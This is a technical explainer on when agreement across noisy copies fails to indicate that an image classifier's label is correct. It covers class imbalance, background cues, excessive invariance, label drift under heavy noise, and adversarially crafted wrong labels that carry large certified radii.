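Suppose 100 judges decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a fox. Each judge is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 97% of the time. If both animals are equally likely beforehand, even a 60 to 40 split gives odds of about 3,325 to 1 in favour of the majority, because each of the 20 extra votes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 1.5^20 is about 3,325.

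If a classifier is right on 60% of photographs and noise never changes its labels, then 100 noisy copies of any photograph will all get the same label. That label will still be right for only 60% of the photographs.

Real classifiers fall between these two cases. Let ρ be the correlation, across images, between one copy's label being right and another's being right. The share of correct votes among $n$ copies then varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent votes:

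$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, 100 copies count as about two independent votes, and so do a million, because the limit is 1/ρ. The standard errors given earlier for the agreement score still hold, since they describe only how often one classifier repeats its label on one image.

### Skewed training data

Kalita and Singh found their clearest stable errors on OCTMNIST, a collection of small retinal scans. Its four classes are normal scans and three conditions, including drusen (deposits under the retina). A frozen ResNet-18 classified only 62.9% of the test scans correctly, but its label stability over the six mild alterations was 0.913.

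If a noisy copy keeps the original image's predicted label, the two predictions are either both right or both wrong. They were both right or both wrong at least 91% of the time here, compared with an expected 53% for two independent classifiers with the same accuracy. Even if every label change had occurred on a wrong prediction, wrong predictions would still have kept their labels on 77% of their copies on average.

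The stability figure is slightly too high, because the 2-degree rotation left these tiny scans unchanged. Gaussian noise, the most disruptive alteration, changed an average of 21.9% of the labels across four convolutional networks. But about 37% of the predictions were wrong, so the noise must have left at least 40% of the wrong labels unchanged.

The likely cause is the mix of classes in the training data. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and normal scans 47%, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A network trained on that mix needs about six times as much evidence to choose "drusen" over "normal" as it would after training on equal numbers. A scan can therefore look more like drusen and still be well inside the region the network labels "normal". The ResNet-18 labelled only 12% of the drusen scans correctly, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its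 other labels.

Kalita and Singh tested other explanations by changing how they trained the networks. They measured the gap between the average consistency score and accuracy, which is large when a network makes many errors but its output rarely changes under noise.

| Network | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap, equal classes | Gap, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen | 0.629 | 0.913 | 0.301 | 0.128 |
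| ResNet-18, frozen, last layer trained for longer | 0.622 | 0.917 | 0.310 | 0.124 |
| ResNet-18, all layers retrained | 0.742 | 0.877 | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18, trained only on retinal scans | 0.753 | 0.953 | 0.206 | 0.078 |
| MobileNetV2, all layers retrained | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.123 | −0.002 |

Training the last layer for longer made no difference. Retraining all layers helped, but the ResNet-18 still recognised only 33% of the drusen scans. Features learned from everyday photographs can't fully explain the gap either, because the network trained only on retinal scans also had a large one. For every network, the gap was much smaller on scans with the same class mix as the training set.

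A designer who knows the new class mix can correct for it without retraining. The correction adds a constant to each class's logit:

$$z_k' = z_k + \log\frac{\pi_k^{\text{new}}}{\pi_k^{\text{train}}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$. Suppose a scan has logits of 2 for "normal" and 1 for "drusen". The correction subtracts 0.64 from the first and adds 1.14 to the second, so the label changes to "drusen". Over 33 runs, the correction reduced the average gap from 0.264 to 0.162 and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. When Kalita and Singh estimated the new class mix from unlabeled scans, the gap fell only to 0.224. They have no explanation for the rest of the gap.

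They then deliberately produced the same problem on CIFAR-10 by removing most of the bird and cat images from the training set of a frozen ResNet-18. They tested the network on equal numbers of images from all ten classes.

| Bird and cat images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
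| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.175 | 0.083 |

With 2% of the training images left, the network got 91% of the birds and cats wrong, but the labels it gave them were nearly as stable as before. The correction removed about 80% of the increase in the gap. This is strong evidence that a skewed class mix can cause stable errors, because only the number of training images changed. However, the experiment covered only one network.

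### Errors made with high confidence

Kalita and Singh found that, on clean images, label stability was barely better than chance at identifying errors among predictions with softmax confidence of at least 0.9 (AUROC 0.508).

The logit margin helps explain this, because at a confidence of 0.9 or more, the predicted class's logit is at least 2.2 above every rival's. By the inequality given earlier, an alteration can change the label only if it shifts the logits by at least 1.55, and most of that shift has to be toward one rival. Mild alterations probably change the label too rarely to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

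Kalita and Singh also measured the rank correlation between label stability and the margin. It averaged 0.55, but fell to 0.07 once they controlled for softmax confidence. A high-confidence error on a clean image will therefore usually look stable too.

### Misleading backgrounds

Cows often stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to use grass as evidence for "cow". It may then label a dog on grass "cow" and keep that label under noise, because pixel noise does little to remove the grass. Noise at a level of 0.25 changes each pixel value a lot, but the changes mostly cancel over a large area. The average colour of a 500-pixel background typically moves by only 0.25/√500, or about 0.01.

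Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and placed them on other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the class 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

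Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made a network output the background's class. In the original photographs, few backgrounds caused errors, and a network needed the background to label about 35% of the images correctly. Relying on the background therefore also produces many correct labels, and agreement under noise can't show which labels depend on it.

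Xiao and colleagues didn't add noise, so their results don't show whether these errors survive it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise to the object and the background separately, at levels from 0.12 to 0.82. Noise on the object did more damage on average, but for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more. Strong noise can therefore spoil a background cue, and some labels that depend on one will flip.

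Noise over the whole picture also damages the object. If it hides the object's details before the background's colour, the classifier may favour the misleading label even more strongly on the noisy copies than on the original image. This is a conjecture, because Moayeri and colleagues measured accuracy with noise in one region at a time.

There is also evidence that some errors of this kind are less stable than they look. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti trained a classifier to associate light fur with cats. For many of the dogs it mislabeled, the deliberate change needed to alter the label was unusually small given the classifier's confidence. When the background is the suspected cause of an error, a more direct test is to replace it and see whether the label changes.

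### Labels that should have changed

A classifier can also ignore features that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that deep networks often give the same output when an image changes in ways that matter to the task. They attribute this partly to the standard training objective, which doesn't encourage a network to use all the relevant features once a few are enough to label the training images.

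Suppose an artist gradually repaints a picture of a cat as a fox. A classifier that relies only on the fur's texture might keep the label "cat" throughout. By the end, the label is wrong, but it could be just as stable under noise as at the start.

Training for stability can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small deliberate changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep a label after the true class had changed. Moayeri and colleagues found that training ResNets on adversarial examples made them depend more on the background relative to the object. A rise in agreement after such training therefore does not by itself show that the labels have become more trustworthy.

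### Drift towards one label

Under heavy noise, some networks give nearly every image the same label. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks on photographs in 16 classes with added uniform noise. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labeled 92% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labeled 62.5% "dog". The most frequent label differed between networks and didn't simply match the most common class in the training data.

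These networks are old, but they behaved much like the earlier hypothetical network that labels almost any very noisy picture "owl". AlexNet's wrong "bottle" labels would therefore mostly survive such noise. People who saw the same noisy pictures still spread their answers across the classes. A larger follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), tested twelve kinds of image damage and found the same difference between networks and people as the images became harder to recognise.

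Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, found a similar bias with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. They used a network trained on clean images and took the most frequent label across noisy copies of each image. At a noise level of 0.5, accuracy was 98% for the best class and zero for more than three quarters of the classes. The noise had probably changed most images' labels to that of the best class.

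Training on noisy images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When training and testing used the same noise level, accuracy at a level of 0.12 was 67% for cats and 92% for automobiles. At 1.0, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this difference between classes "a serious fairness issue".

Mohapatra and colleagues trace part of the bias to the shape of the regions that the classifier assigns to each class. Suppose a classifier of points on a plane outputs "cat" inside a circle of radius 1 and "fox" everywhere else. For a point at the centre, the expected agreement score is

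$$A = 1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

At a noise level of 0.5, 86% of the noisy copies of the centre point fall inside the "cat" circle. At a level of 1, only 39% do, and the share is even lower for points further out, so the smoothed classifier never outputs "cat". At this higher level, a point at distance 3 from the centre keeps the label "fox" on 99% of its copies. If that point is really a cat, the wrong label scores 0.99, while a correct "cat" label at the centre scores 0.39.

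To check for drift, an engineer can count how often the network assigns each label to the noisy copies of a test set with equal numbers of each class. If one label accounts for far more than its share, the noise is too strong for that network, or the network needs training on noisy images.

### Wrong labels with large certificates

Someone who knows the classifier can also deliberately create wrong labels that survive the noise. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows how to alter an image, in a way people hardly notice, so that a smoothed classifier gives it a wrong label and a large certified radius.

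On CIFAR-10, the altered images had a larger average radius than natural ones at all four noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, the averages were 0.65 and 0.47. An altered image has a radius of 0.65 only if at least 90% of its noisy copies get the same wrong label. On ImageNet, the altered images had a slightly larger average radius than natural ones at a noise level of 0.25, but a clearly smaller one at 0.5 and 1.0.

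The certificates are still valid because they cover only small changes to the altered image. Ghiasi and colleagues altered the originals by more than the certified distance. They warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

### Correct labels that flip

The opposite failure is a correct label that changes under noise. Han and colleagues found low agreement on images with little contrast, so a grey cat on a grey sofa could have a correct label and a poor score. The correct "cat" label at the centre of the circle is another example. It changes because the region is small compared with the noise.

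These flips create a lot of work if a system sends every unstable prediction to a person. A strict rule that accepted only images certified by Kalita and Singh's method, at an error rate of 0.05, would reject about 63 correct predictions in every 100 images to avoid 13 errors. A direct count would reject fewer predictions, because many of the uncertified labels would have survived the alterations.

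### Counting both failures

An engineer can measure both failures on labeled images that the classifier did not train on. The first step is to fix the noise level, the number of copies and a threshold for calling a prediction stable, such as an agreement score of at least 0.9. The engineer then sorts the images into four groups. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
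|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| Unstable | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Stable predictions are right 93% of the time, compared with 89% for all predictions, so agreement is informative here. But 60 of the 110 errors are stable. A person who checks only the 120 images with unstable predictions would miss those 60 errors and find the other 50, along with 70 correct labels.

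The next comparison is with softmax confidence, if it is available. Suppose the 120 images with the lowest confidence contain 65 errors, 15 more than the 120 images flagged by agreement. Agreement could still be useful if it finds different errors, so the engineer should also count how many of its 50 errors are not among these 65.

Splitting the table by true class can reveal the cause of the stable errors. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 images show foxes:

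| | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Unstable and right | Unstable and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 foxes | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 920 other images | 800 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Foxes make up 8% of the images but account for two thirds of the stable errors, which suggests that the training set had too few fox images. Splitting the stable errors by predicted label would show whether most of them share the same wrong label.

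How well the table applies to new images also depends on their class mix. If the engineer moves the classifier to a place where 40% of the pictures show foxes, and nothing else changes, 74% of its stable predictions will be right instead of 93%. Each image's agreement score will stay the same, so the engineer needs labeled images from the new place, or at least a good estimate of its class mix, to notice the drop.
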